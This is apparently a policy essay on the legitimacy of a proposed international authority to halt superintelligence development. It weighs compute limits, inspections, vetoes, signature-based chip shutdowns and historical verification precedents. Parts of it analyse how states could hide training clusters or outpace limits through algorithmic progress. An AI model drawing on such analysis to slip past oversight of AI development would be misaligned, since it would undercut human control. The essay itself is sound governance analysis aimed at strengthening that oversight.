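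The general ban would probably not violate the short list of rights if the danger were credible, although the lost benefits would still count against it. Refusals of particular exceptions could be much harder to defend. The draft would let either the United States or China veto an exception for a medical model without giving reasons, even if the technical body had found the model safe. If one of them kept blocking such models to protect its own drug companies, it would be letting patients die for commercial advantage, and an authority that allowed this to continue would be persisting in a serious injustice. The treaty could require published safety grounds for every refusal and let an independent tribunal overturn a veto that had none.

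## Comparative benefit over the feasible alternatives

An authority that respected every right on the short list could still be a poor way to keep people safe. Buchanan and Keohane argue that global institutions are justified mainly by the benefits they provide, so an institution that cannot do the job its founders cite to justify it has a weaker claim to rule. A halt authority's job would be to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

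The criterion requires comparing the authority with the best alternative that is feasible and minimally morally acceptable. Comparing it only with an unrestrained race would be too easy a test, because almost any plan looks good beside one.

Let *H* be the value of having the authority, *N* the value of having no institution, *A* the value of the best feasible alternative, *T* the cost of switching to it, and *m* the largest difference that is still insignificant. The authority passes the test if *H* > *N* and *A* − *T* ≤ *H* + *m*. Buchanan and Keohane state the test in words and don't give a value for *m*.

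### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 points and that, with no institution to restrain AI, the chance of one over the next twenty years is 10%. National licensing would remove three-tenths of that danger and cost half a point in delayed medicines and other benefits. A halt authority would remove seven-tenths of the danger and cost three points. The expected loss is the remaining danger plus the delayed benefits, so the lowest number in each row is best:

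| Assumptions | No institution | National licensing | Halt authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Licensing removes six-tenths of the danger | 10 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| The initial danger is 2% | 2 | 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 |
| Evasion means the halt removes only four-tenths | 10 | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The halt authority wins in the first row and loses in the other three. With the original effectiveness and costs, it beats licensing whenever the initial danger is above 6.25%. Between 5% and 6.25%, licensing is better by less than half a point. If half a point is too little to count as significant, the authority still passes in that range, but it fails below 5%.

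Experts disagree about the danger by more than this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

How heavily catastrophe is weighed against delay matters just as much, and no survey can settle it. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might count extinction as a loss of 1,000 points. Even with an initial danger of 2%, the expected loss would then be 9 points under the halt and 14.5 under licensing.

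### Voluntary pacing by companies

The least demanding alternative is for companies to slow down by themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay.

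The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect a day later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters use a model to project when AI will reach milestones, such as doing all the work of a top AI researcher, and compare the dates with and without a policy. Their uncertainty is wide, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

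The six-week pause causes a delay of only a few days because the company postpones one large training run but continues its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving their methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. This shorter pause would have a much larger effect because it would slow the research again with every new model.

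The estimate is of little use for judging a global halt. It covers one run by one company whose rivals carry on, whereas a halt authority would stop every large run for years and restrict research too. It would be a mistake to scale the estimate up in proportion and conclude that a twenty-year halt would gain little more than a year, because a forbidden run, unlike a postponed one, doesn't take place. But the estimate does suggest that a halt might gain little time if it left research unrestricted.

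Companies could do more together. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company use no more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. The company in their example starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think this most likely won't be enough, and they want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable.

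Voluntary pacing is a useful first step because it requires few resources and gives nobody new power. But it is a weak alternative to a halt authority because any company can abandon it when a competitor gets ahead.

### National licensing

A government could forbid companies to train or release powerful models without a licence. Amodei favours something similar, with mandatory testing and a power to block training when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if this waiting period applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

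One objection is that other countries would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that should matter more as AI does more of the research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal.

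These are good reasons to think that a country could slow down for a while without losing its lead, but they do not show that it could stop for decades. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. The choice between national licensing and a halt authority therefore depends heavily on how long the safety research will take. If it takes two years, licensing might give most of the protection without a global body that could tell other countries what to do, but if it takes twenty, no single country's law can provide enough time.

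### An inspectorate that cannot order a halt

Governments could instead create a body that inspects and reports but gives no orders. Larsen and Dean's proposal includes a system that such a body could use. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the totals.

Whether inspections alone are enough depends on why the laboratories are racing. If two laboratories would each gladly stop once they were sure the other had stopped, reliable inspections would give them that assurance, and neither would need an order to halt. But if one of them wants to build superintelligence whatever the other does, inspections would reveal that it was racing without stopping it.

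An inspectorate checking for runs above the MIRI draft's limit would also need to be far more accurate than one enforcing a 15% cap. In a longer version of the cap proposal under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough for the cap, but if a company owned a million H100s, 6% of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in under ten hours.

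The best alternative is probably a combination in which the United States and China each license their own companies under limits they have agreed on, and a joint inspectorate confirms that both are complying. The limits could aim to slow AI down without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed an international plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

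A halt authority would have to add significantly to this combination. Under the MIRI draft, it might do little to restrain the two founders, since either could veto an order to pause its own company's run. It would do more to restrain everyone else, because it could apply one limit in every member country and act quickly when a new competitor appeared. The signature scheme would add a shutdown that no government could quietly waive for its own laboratories. If Washington and Beijing reliably stopped their own companies whenever inspectors raised an alarm, the case for a separate body with the power to order halts would be much weaker.

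Moving from inspections to a halt would be relatively easy, because the inspectors would already know where the chips were. Waiting could still be harmful, since a halt on training cannot undo a dangerous model that someone has already trained.

### How long a compute limit would work

Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities. At its peak, each performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve half of that. The cluster therefore performs

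16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed it needs about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. The draft's figures are half as long because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast but less precisely.

Better algorithms shorten these times. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the draft assumes, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would then take 10²², and the small cluster could train it in 15 days. After just two years, the cluster could train it in about five months.

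Newer research suggests that the limit could become ineffective sooner. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability, then compared each model's ability with its training compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, or a hundredfold in 2.6 years. But their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because they had only three families of models for estimating how much extra compute helps.

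Algorithmic progress may be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of perhaps only twentyfold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. This shows that applying one rate at every scale could be badly wrong, but it doesn't settle how fast the draft's monitoring threshold would become obsolete, because that threshold is a million times larger.

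Even if training took a hundred times less compute, a small cluster might still be unable to train a superintelligence. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold a year, it would take nearly ten years before a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained with 10²² FLOP. If it fell sixfold a year, it would take six. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

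Cheaper hardware would make enforcement harder too. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% each year. After five years at that rate, the capacity of sixteen H100s would cost about $135,000 instead of $500,000, and many more people could afford it.

A limit on compute therefore protects people for only a few years unless something also slows the research. The draft's hundredfold gap between monitoring and prohibition would last twenty years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 26% a year. Lowering the limits would help for a time, but eventually they would cover ordinary computers. This is the practical argument for the draft's research ban, setting aside moral objections to it.

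AI may also speed up the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI taking over more of the work while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model doesn't account for a shortage of compute for training or experiments, which could hold progress back. A halt would be intended to create that shortage. But if companies could still use existing models for research, a halt might slow progress less than its supporters hoped.

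The signature scheme has the same weakness over a shorter period. If the three bodies cut the world's compute by 90%, threefold yearly progress in algorithms would make up the loss in 2.1 years, about as long as Buterin wants the pause to last. Sixfold progress would do so in 1.3 years. Recovery would probably take longer than this, because researchers would have so little hardware for experiments. The scheme would still be better suited to a short delay in an emergency than to preventing superintelligence for decades.

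### Hidden projects and countries outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are less sure about smaller ones. The times below assume 16-bit numbers, half of peak speed and no better algorithms:

| Hidden cluster | How hard it would be to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
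|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Possibly quite difficult | 8 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably fairly easy | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |

A secret project could break the treaty's limit within weeks and still be decades from the scale of a leading 2025 model. The halt would keep much of its value despite some cheating if inspectors found the large clusters and the cheats did not discover much better methods.

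The same reasoning supports MIRI's case that a halt can work without universal membership. A country outside the treaty would need advanced chips, and their supply has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. American companies design most of the chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the specialised memory. If the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply outsiders, the outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.

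On this account, which countries join matters more than how many. A treaty would probably fail without China but would lose almost nothing without Bolivia. Export controls have also failed to prevent the smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and a treaty that included China would have a much better chance of stopping that trade.

MIRI lists several ways outsiders could still defeat the halt. They could hire researchers from member countries or host a member's secret project. They could rush to build superintelligence, and members who doubted that anyone could stop them might abandon the treaty and join the race. Outsiders could also keep improving algorithms, although MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage.

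That last expectation is less certain than the rest. A country with 10,000 H100s would take over three years to match Grok 4's training compute. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the country could train an equally capable model in about four months. An isolated country might not keep up that pace, but it would start with all the research published before the ban and every model whose weights were already public.

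### New methods and lost benefits

A new method could undermine the halt without warning. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which amounted to roughly two years' progress at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains measured at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from an older design to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like this, a limit could hold for a decade and then fail within months. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan might fail if a different approach to AI needed far less compute. They wrote in 2025 that the plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if they delayed.

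Amodei objects that a halt would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A global halt that included those states would largely answer his second point, but not the first. The lost benefits, such as better medicines and tools, would also add up each year, while improving algorithms made the halt less protective. A halt authority may therefore satisfy the criterion in its first five years and fail it in its twentieth, even if nobody breaks the rules.

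Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder. This could happen if factories kept producing chips during the halt, because developers could then make a sudden leap when it ended. The Council's power to cap chip production under the MIRI draft would reduce this problem. A halt would still only postpone the danger unless it produced something that made resuming safer, such as reliable alignment methods.

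### Evidence before the authority exists

Buchanan and Keohane count stability as a virtue, which gives a working institution some protection against being replaced by a slightly better one. A proposed authority lacks that protection, so its supporters would have to show in advance that it was worth setting up. They could test several of their assumptions.

The most useful test might be for governments to hide clusters of different sizes and give inspectors the draft's 120 days to find them. Even a 90% success rate would leave a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent secret projects escaped detection. The results would show which sizes inspectors tended to miss, and the table above suggests how much harm a cluster of each size could do.

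Researchers could also measure algorithmic progress at the relevant scale by training a model each year with 10²² FLOP and the best available methods, then checking how much training compute the same ability required in the past. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would run away, more than all the other inputs combined. That estimate mostly concerns the cost of running models, so a halt authority would need its own measurements of training efficiency.

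The alternatives also need a fair trial. If companies published audited figures and slowed down when their rivals did, an inspectorate might be enough. If the figures showed that companies were racing and national regulators let them continue, the case for a power to halt would be much stronger. Governments could run this trial while they built the inspection system, which a halt would require anyway.

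No trial can measure the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, since it would happen at most once. The founders could still publish their estimate, their reasons for it and the probability below which they would stop supporting a halt. They could do the same for their other assumptions, including how many hidden clusters inspectors should find and how fast algorithms could improve before the limits stopped working. If the results missed these thresholds, the treaty could require members to vote on whether to replace the authority with the best alternative then available.

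## Institutional integrity and the body's own rules

Institutional integrity, the last of Buchanan and Keohane's substantive criteria, concerns whether an institution lives up to the rules and goals it proclaims. A halt authority could outperform every alternative in its early years and later fail this criterion, for example if its inspectors began to skip certain sites or its council let a favoured member train a model above the limit.

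### Broken promises and self-defeating rules

Buchanan and Keohane test an institution's integrity in two ways. They ask whether it shows a pattern of egregious departures from its own procedures or goals, a test that allows for isolated, ordinary mistakes. They also ask whether its procedures predictably undermine its goals, which can count against an institution even when its officials obey every rule.

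Buchanan and Keohane's main example of a broken promise is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program. During the sanctions of the 1990s, it let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food, without easing the pressure on Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam and his associates, and at least one senior UN official profited. Corrupt companies can cheat even an honest institution. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that the people responsible for catching them, in the Security Council's oversight bodies and the Secretary-General's office, did not follow the UN's own procedures for accountability.

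The International Monetary Fund (IMF) illustrates the second test. It lends to governments in difficulty on condition that they change their policies. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the IMF systematically relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A borrower that expects its patron to step in has little reason to keep its promises. If a halt authority shut down a Brazilian company's oversized training run but overlooked one for the American or Chinese military, it would make the same mistake, and other governments would conclude that the limit applied only to weak countries.

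Integrity differs from comparative benefit, though the two are easy to confuse because a corrupt institution usually performs badly too. Suppose two inspectorates each find nine out of ten hidden clusters this year. Both choose sites by the same published rule, except that one avoids sites belonging to its largest donor. They have done equally well so far, but that donor can safely cheat next year. The difference does not yet show up in comparative benefit, but it matters for integrity, which also concerns how an institution will act later, even if its goals change.

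A halt authority's goals are supposed to change. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the world uses the halt to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and then builds it safely. Officials who had spent decades forbidding large training runs might then have to supervise them.

The first test depends on the body's conduct, which nobody can examine while the body does not exist. The best evidence is how similar bodies behaved when powerful members wanted something the rules were meant to prevent. The second test needs only a set of rules, so it can already be applied to a draft treaty.

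### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported to the Security Council that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported missiles of prohibited range and had overseen or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions (Amorim, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

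Iraq had also hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995, so the inspectors turned to foreign intelligence services. Time magazine reported that a leading inspector, Scott Ritter, obtained radio scanners from Israel's Mossad, and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks to listen to security units. The United States later installed its own equipment to intercept these units' coded messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials confirmed doing this at UNSCOM's request. They gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM's work helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

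UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about a second operation. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, which reported that American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. The White House would not comment directly. CBS News reported a more serious claim by Ritter, that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, but noted that he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

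UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about the hidden antennas. Even if they were telling the truth, their institution had a problem with integrity. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution without integrity lacks ways to correct its officials' failings, and an inspectorate that does not know what its own equipment is transmitting lacks a very basic one. Iraq had barred the inspectors before most of these reports appeared, so the reports did not end the inspections, but they made it harder to defend sending UNSCOM back. The Amorim panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts lent by governments, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

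A halt authority should therefore employ its own inspectors and run its own equipment. Governments could still give it intelligence, as they have given satellite images and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Information flowing the other way, from the inspection body to governments, damaged UNSCOM.

The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. This requirement is at least open, so nobody could accuse the authority of hypocrisy. But the draft does not prohibit the two governments from using the information for other purposes. A country that expected an inspector's floor plan to reach foreign military planners would have a good reason to hide its data centres, which would undermine the inspections.

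### The inspection that nobody requests

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory that it suspects of a breach. The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or at least 31 governments, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

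No member is known to have used this seemingly formidable power. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

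Governments probably hold back because requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. It may have to reveal how it got its information. If the accused has moved the weapons in time, a clean report will make a guilty government look innocent. The accused can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. The possibility of such an inspection may have deterred cheating at first, but after nearly thirty years without one, it is unlikely to deter a determined cheat.

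A halt authority's inspections of suspicious sites should not depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. The treaty could require a fixed number of inspections each year, and have the authority choose some sites at random and others when its technical staff found signs listed in advance, such as a factory using far more electricity than its output could explain. Governments would find such visits less embarrassing to accept, and inspectors would get regular practice.

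### An exemption for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports that a country could divert to weapons. In 1992 its members agreed not to supply countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless those countries opened all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection.

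India built a nuclear arsenal and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group still exempted it from the 1992 condition on 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It planned to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection.

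The group followed its own procedure, since it decides by consensus and all 45 members let the exemption pass. But the decision did not fit the group's purpose, because it exempted the country whose test had led to the group's creation. Supporters could reply that more Indian reactors came under inspection than before, and that India had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. These are serious arguments, and one exemption does not establish a pattern. Still, Pakistan could point out that the group had made the exception for a named country instead of setting conditions that others could meet. China went on to supply Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

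Requiring consensus did not protect the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had misgivings, and any of them could have blocked the exemption, but a small country that did so alone would have angered the United States and India. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block an exemption, but that offers no protection if both want exemptions. The United States might accept a Chinese military model in return for China accepting an American one.

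A halt authority should set the conditions for exemptions before anyone applies, and write them without naming any country. Each exemption should expire after a few years, so that the applicant has to show again that it meets the conditions.

### Inspecting the two founders

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party may request one if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the technical body's analysis may also lead the Executive Council to propose one. The country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

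The convention's most important rule is that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The draft reverses this by requiring every Council member to agree to an inspection, including the accused. If American satellites showed that an aluminium smelter in northern China was using as much power as ever but no longer shipping aluminium, the United States could ask for an inspection, but China could end the procedure by voting no. The United States could block a Chinese request to inspect an American air base in the same way.

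Inspectors would still have continuous access to declared data centres, so the gap affects only undeclared sites. But a government would hide a forbidden project at an undeclared site, and the two governments that can refuse are the ones best able to build superintelligence. On its own, this rule would fail Buchanan and Keohane's second test.

Under the draft, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, using satellites, intercepted signals, informants and all the technical body's data, so neither would have to trust the Council or the other. Much of Cold War arms control worked this way, with each side checking the other. Scher and colleagues think neither power would accept anything less.

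Their own assessment of the methods shows the limits of this answer. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more and only somewhat useful at 1,000, and they do not rate it as useful at 100. They rate physical inspections as very useful even at 100. Tracking chip sales and protecting whistleblowers would also help with small clusters, but someone would still have to go inside to confirm any suspicions. The veto would therefore block inspections of small clusters, where the alternatives are weakest.

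A refusal might itself be revealing, just as a used-car seller's refusal to allow an inspection suggests a bad car. How much it reveals depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Imagine 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 50 hide a forbidden cluster, and suppose that guilty governments refuse inspection 95% of the time:

| How often innocent governments refuse | Guilty refusals | Innocent refusals | Chance that a refusal means guilt |
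|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time, to protect military secrets | About 48 | 475 | 9% |
| 5% of the time | About 48 | About 48 | 50% |

If refusals are routine, the other side can learn very little from one. The treaty could make them rarer by letting hosts cover sensitive equipment during a visit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

If the United States and China each verify the other's compliance themselves, that also does nothing for the other parties. Japan could not check an American claim that China was cheating, or a joint assurance from both powers that neither was. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that its intelligence services had wrongly reported, so other governments would have good reason to want evidence from someone else.

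A modest change would close most of the gap. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each at the other's declared nuclear sites, without a vote on each visit. The MIRI draft's cap of 20 could work similarly if each founder had the right to ten inspections a year in the other's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the technical body could order the remaining ten. Both founders would dislike this, but if they refused ten visits a year, it would be hard to believe they had stopped training.

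### Telling when a temporary halt should end

The draft treaty presents the halt as temporary. Its title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and its preamble to preventing this "under present conditions". Yet the treaty has unlimited duration, and none of its articles specifies what would have to change for the halt to end.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions in their commentary that may include a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders might add progress on unemployment, concentrated power or geopolitical instability.

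It would be hard to tell when these conditions were met, because the commentary does not specify how many years of success would be enough or whose agreement would count as a consensus. Unemployment and concentrated power are permanent political problems, so a government that wanted to prolong the halt could always cite one of them. The United States and China, two of the parties best placed to prolong it, would benefit from keeping everyone else behind.

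The halt would also limit the evidence needed to end it. Researchers could test alignment methods on existing models and on small new ones, but not on anything close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. If they are right, a long record of success with weaker models would be encouraging but not conclusive, and cautious experts could reasonably withhold their agreement forever.

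The sanctions on Iraq show how this can go wrong even when the condition sounds definite. By early 1999, as Arms Control Today reported, the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq be fully disarmed before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. More inspections could not have settled the dispute, because, as the Amorim panel noted, complete verification might be unattainable and the acceptable amount of uncertainty "is a policy judgement". Nobody had made that judgement in advance, so each government could apply its own standard.

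The draft's vagueness matters for integrity because nobody can show that an institution has broken a promise to stop if it never said when it would stop. Some flexibility is defensible, since tests fixed today might look foolish in fifteen years and developers could train their models to pass them. The treaty could therefore fix the procedure and leave the tests open to revision. An independent scientific panel could report to each three-yearly review on which conditions remained unmet, what evidence would satisfy them and how much remaining risk the panel considered acceptable. If the panel found that all the conditions had been met, the Council would have to vote on ending the halt.

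The authority could also loosen the limit in stages. It might raise the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, allow a few closely supervised runs, and study the resulting models for two years before deciding on the next step. This would supply some of the missing evidence. The early steps would be fairly safe because many existing models already exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but for the same reason they would teach researchers less about superintelligence than later, riskier steps would. Staging makes the decision to end a halt easier, but someone would still have to accept a risk that earlier tests had not fully measured.

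### Whether the signers would refuse

The signature scheme has simpler rules, so its integrity depends almost entirely on the people who hold the keys. After five uneventful years, each of the three bodies would have signed about 260 times in a row. If a crisis then came, the signers would have to refuse for the first time, at enormous cost to the companies and governments that had come to rely on their signature.

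Some of those governments might pay the signers' salaries. Buterin's proposal leaves open how the three bodies would be funded. If one of them depended on yearly contributions from countries with large AI industries, its officials would know that they could lose their budget or their jobs by refusing. The IMF's record suggests that they would often give way. They could do so without breaking a rule, by saying that the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough.

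The scheme's one good defence against this is that a single refusal is enough. Suppose each of the three bodies has only a 30% chance of refusing when it should. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they all depend on the same funder and give way together, the chance is only 30%, and adding more bodies with that funder would not raise it.

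Scher and colleagues mention a related idea, in which chips would need continuing approval from several governments. If a country left the treaty, the others could stop approving its chips. Rival governments would probably be willing to do that to one another. They would be much less willing to shut down their own hardware, which is what refusing a signature would do in Buterin's scheme. Every funder with a data centre would therefore have the same reason to object.

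A levy on chip sales, fixed for ten years at a time, would make it harder for funders to punish a refusal. Directors could serve a single long term, so they would not need anyone's support for reappointment. Each body could also publish in advance the kinds of incident that would lead it to refuse, making it harder to explain away a warning under pressure.

None of this would prove that the signers could resist pressure in a crisis, but a yearly drill would provide some evidence. On a date announced well ahead, one of the bodies could withhold its signature for a day. The drill would take up about 0.3% of the year's computing time. It would show whether the chips stopped and which governments tried to get their own data centres excused.

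## Transparency when some information is dangerous

Anyone could watch a drill of the signature scheme and see whether the chips stopped, but little else about a halt authority would be so easy to check. To judge its record on human rights, benefits and integrity, outsiders would need to know how inspectors treated the researchers they questioned, how many hidden clusters they missed and whether anyone got a secret exemption. Some of that information could also help someone build the AI that the authority exists to prevent.

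### Disclosure as a proxy

Buchanan and Keohane use openness as a proxy for the substantive criteria, and count persistent secrecy against an institution, because outsiders can check openness more easily than the criteria themselves. A journalist in Nairobi cannot tell whether inspectors skipped a data centre in Nevada, for example, but she can tell whether officials answer when she asks how they choose sites.

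The inference works best when honest institutions have little to lose by opening their files. A halt authority might have a lot to lose, since its files could include cheap ways to train powerful AI and the locations of chips that could be used to do it. Both an honest authority and a corrupt one would keep those secret, so outsiders couldn't use that secrecy to tell them apart. But an honest authority would have little reason to hide how its members voted. The proxy can still work if the authority separates dangerous information from information that is merely awkward, so that outsiders know which refusals to disclose should worry them.

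Openness is also part of the authority's job. Buchanan and Keohane argue that global institutions exist mainly to help parties coordinate, and so must provide them with reliable information. During a halt, each government needs to know whether the others have stopped training. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that nobody else is running a secret project. If the authority kept its findings to itself, a government that wrongly suspected its rivals might start training again.

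Buchanan and Keohane set four conditions that information must meet to help people judge officials by the existing terms of accountability. People must be able to get it with reasonable effort and expense. Someone must have put it together and interpreted it. It must reach those entitled to judge the institution, and they must be motivated to use it properly.

If the authority recorded the power use of a million chips every minute and sent the Canadian parliament all 1.44 billion readings each day, the parliament would learn almost nothing. It would learn much more from a one-page statement that no declared Canadian site had broken the limit, but that inspectors could not account for 300 chips. It is harder to ensure that governments are motivated to expose violations. The United States and China would be keen to expose each other's cheating, but if they had quietly agreed to allow each other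 one military project, neither would want to expose anything.

Meeting these conditions achieves only narrow transparency. A campaigner who thinks the wrong governments are judging the authority is not one of the judges, so they need broad transparency to make their case. Buchanan and Keohane point out that such critics can reuse information that officials produced for insiders. They might, for example, use a table of rejected medical training runs, compiled for the Council, as evidence that the limit was too strict.

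The duty of public justification also requires that critics be able to judge whether the official reasons are sound, and whether they fit the current terms of accountability or are grounds for changing them. Critics could do this fairly easily for the limit on training. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Publishing that argument would endanger nobody, and people who give more weight to the benefits lost under a low limit could dispute it.

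### What publication would give away

A halt authority would hold at least six kinds of information, and a single rule on secrecy would suit them badly:

| Information | What full publication could reveal | What to publish, and who could see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and rules | Governments' bargaining positions | Publish both at once, and records of the debates later |
| Reasons for the limits | Which abilities appear at which scale | Publish the argument; show detailed test results to independent scientists |
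| Inspection results | Site layouts, and the kinds of cluster that inspectors miss | Publish verdicts and totals; show the failures to cleared reviewers |
| Chip locations | Targets for theft, sabotage or attack | Publish national totals; tell inspectors and the host government |
| Research methods | Recipes for more capable AI | Publish general categories; show details to cleared experts |
| Intelligence sources | An informant's identity or a satellite's abilities | Publish that secret evidence exists; show it to a tribunal |

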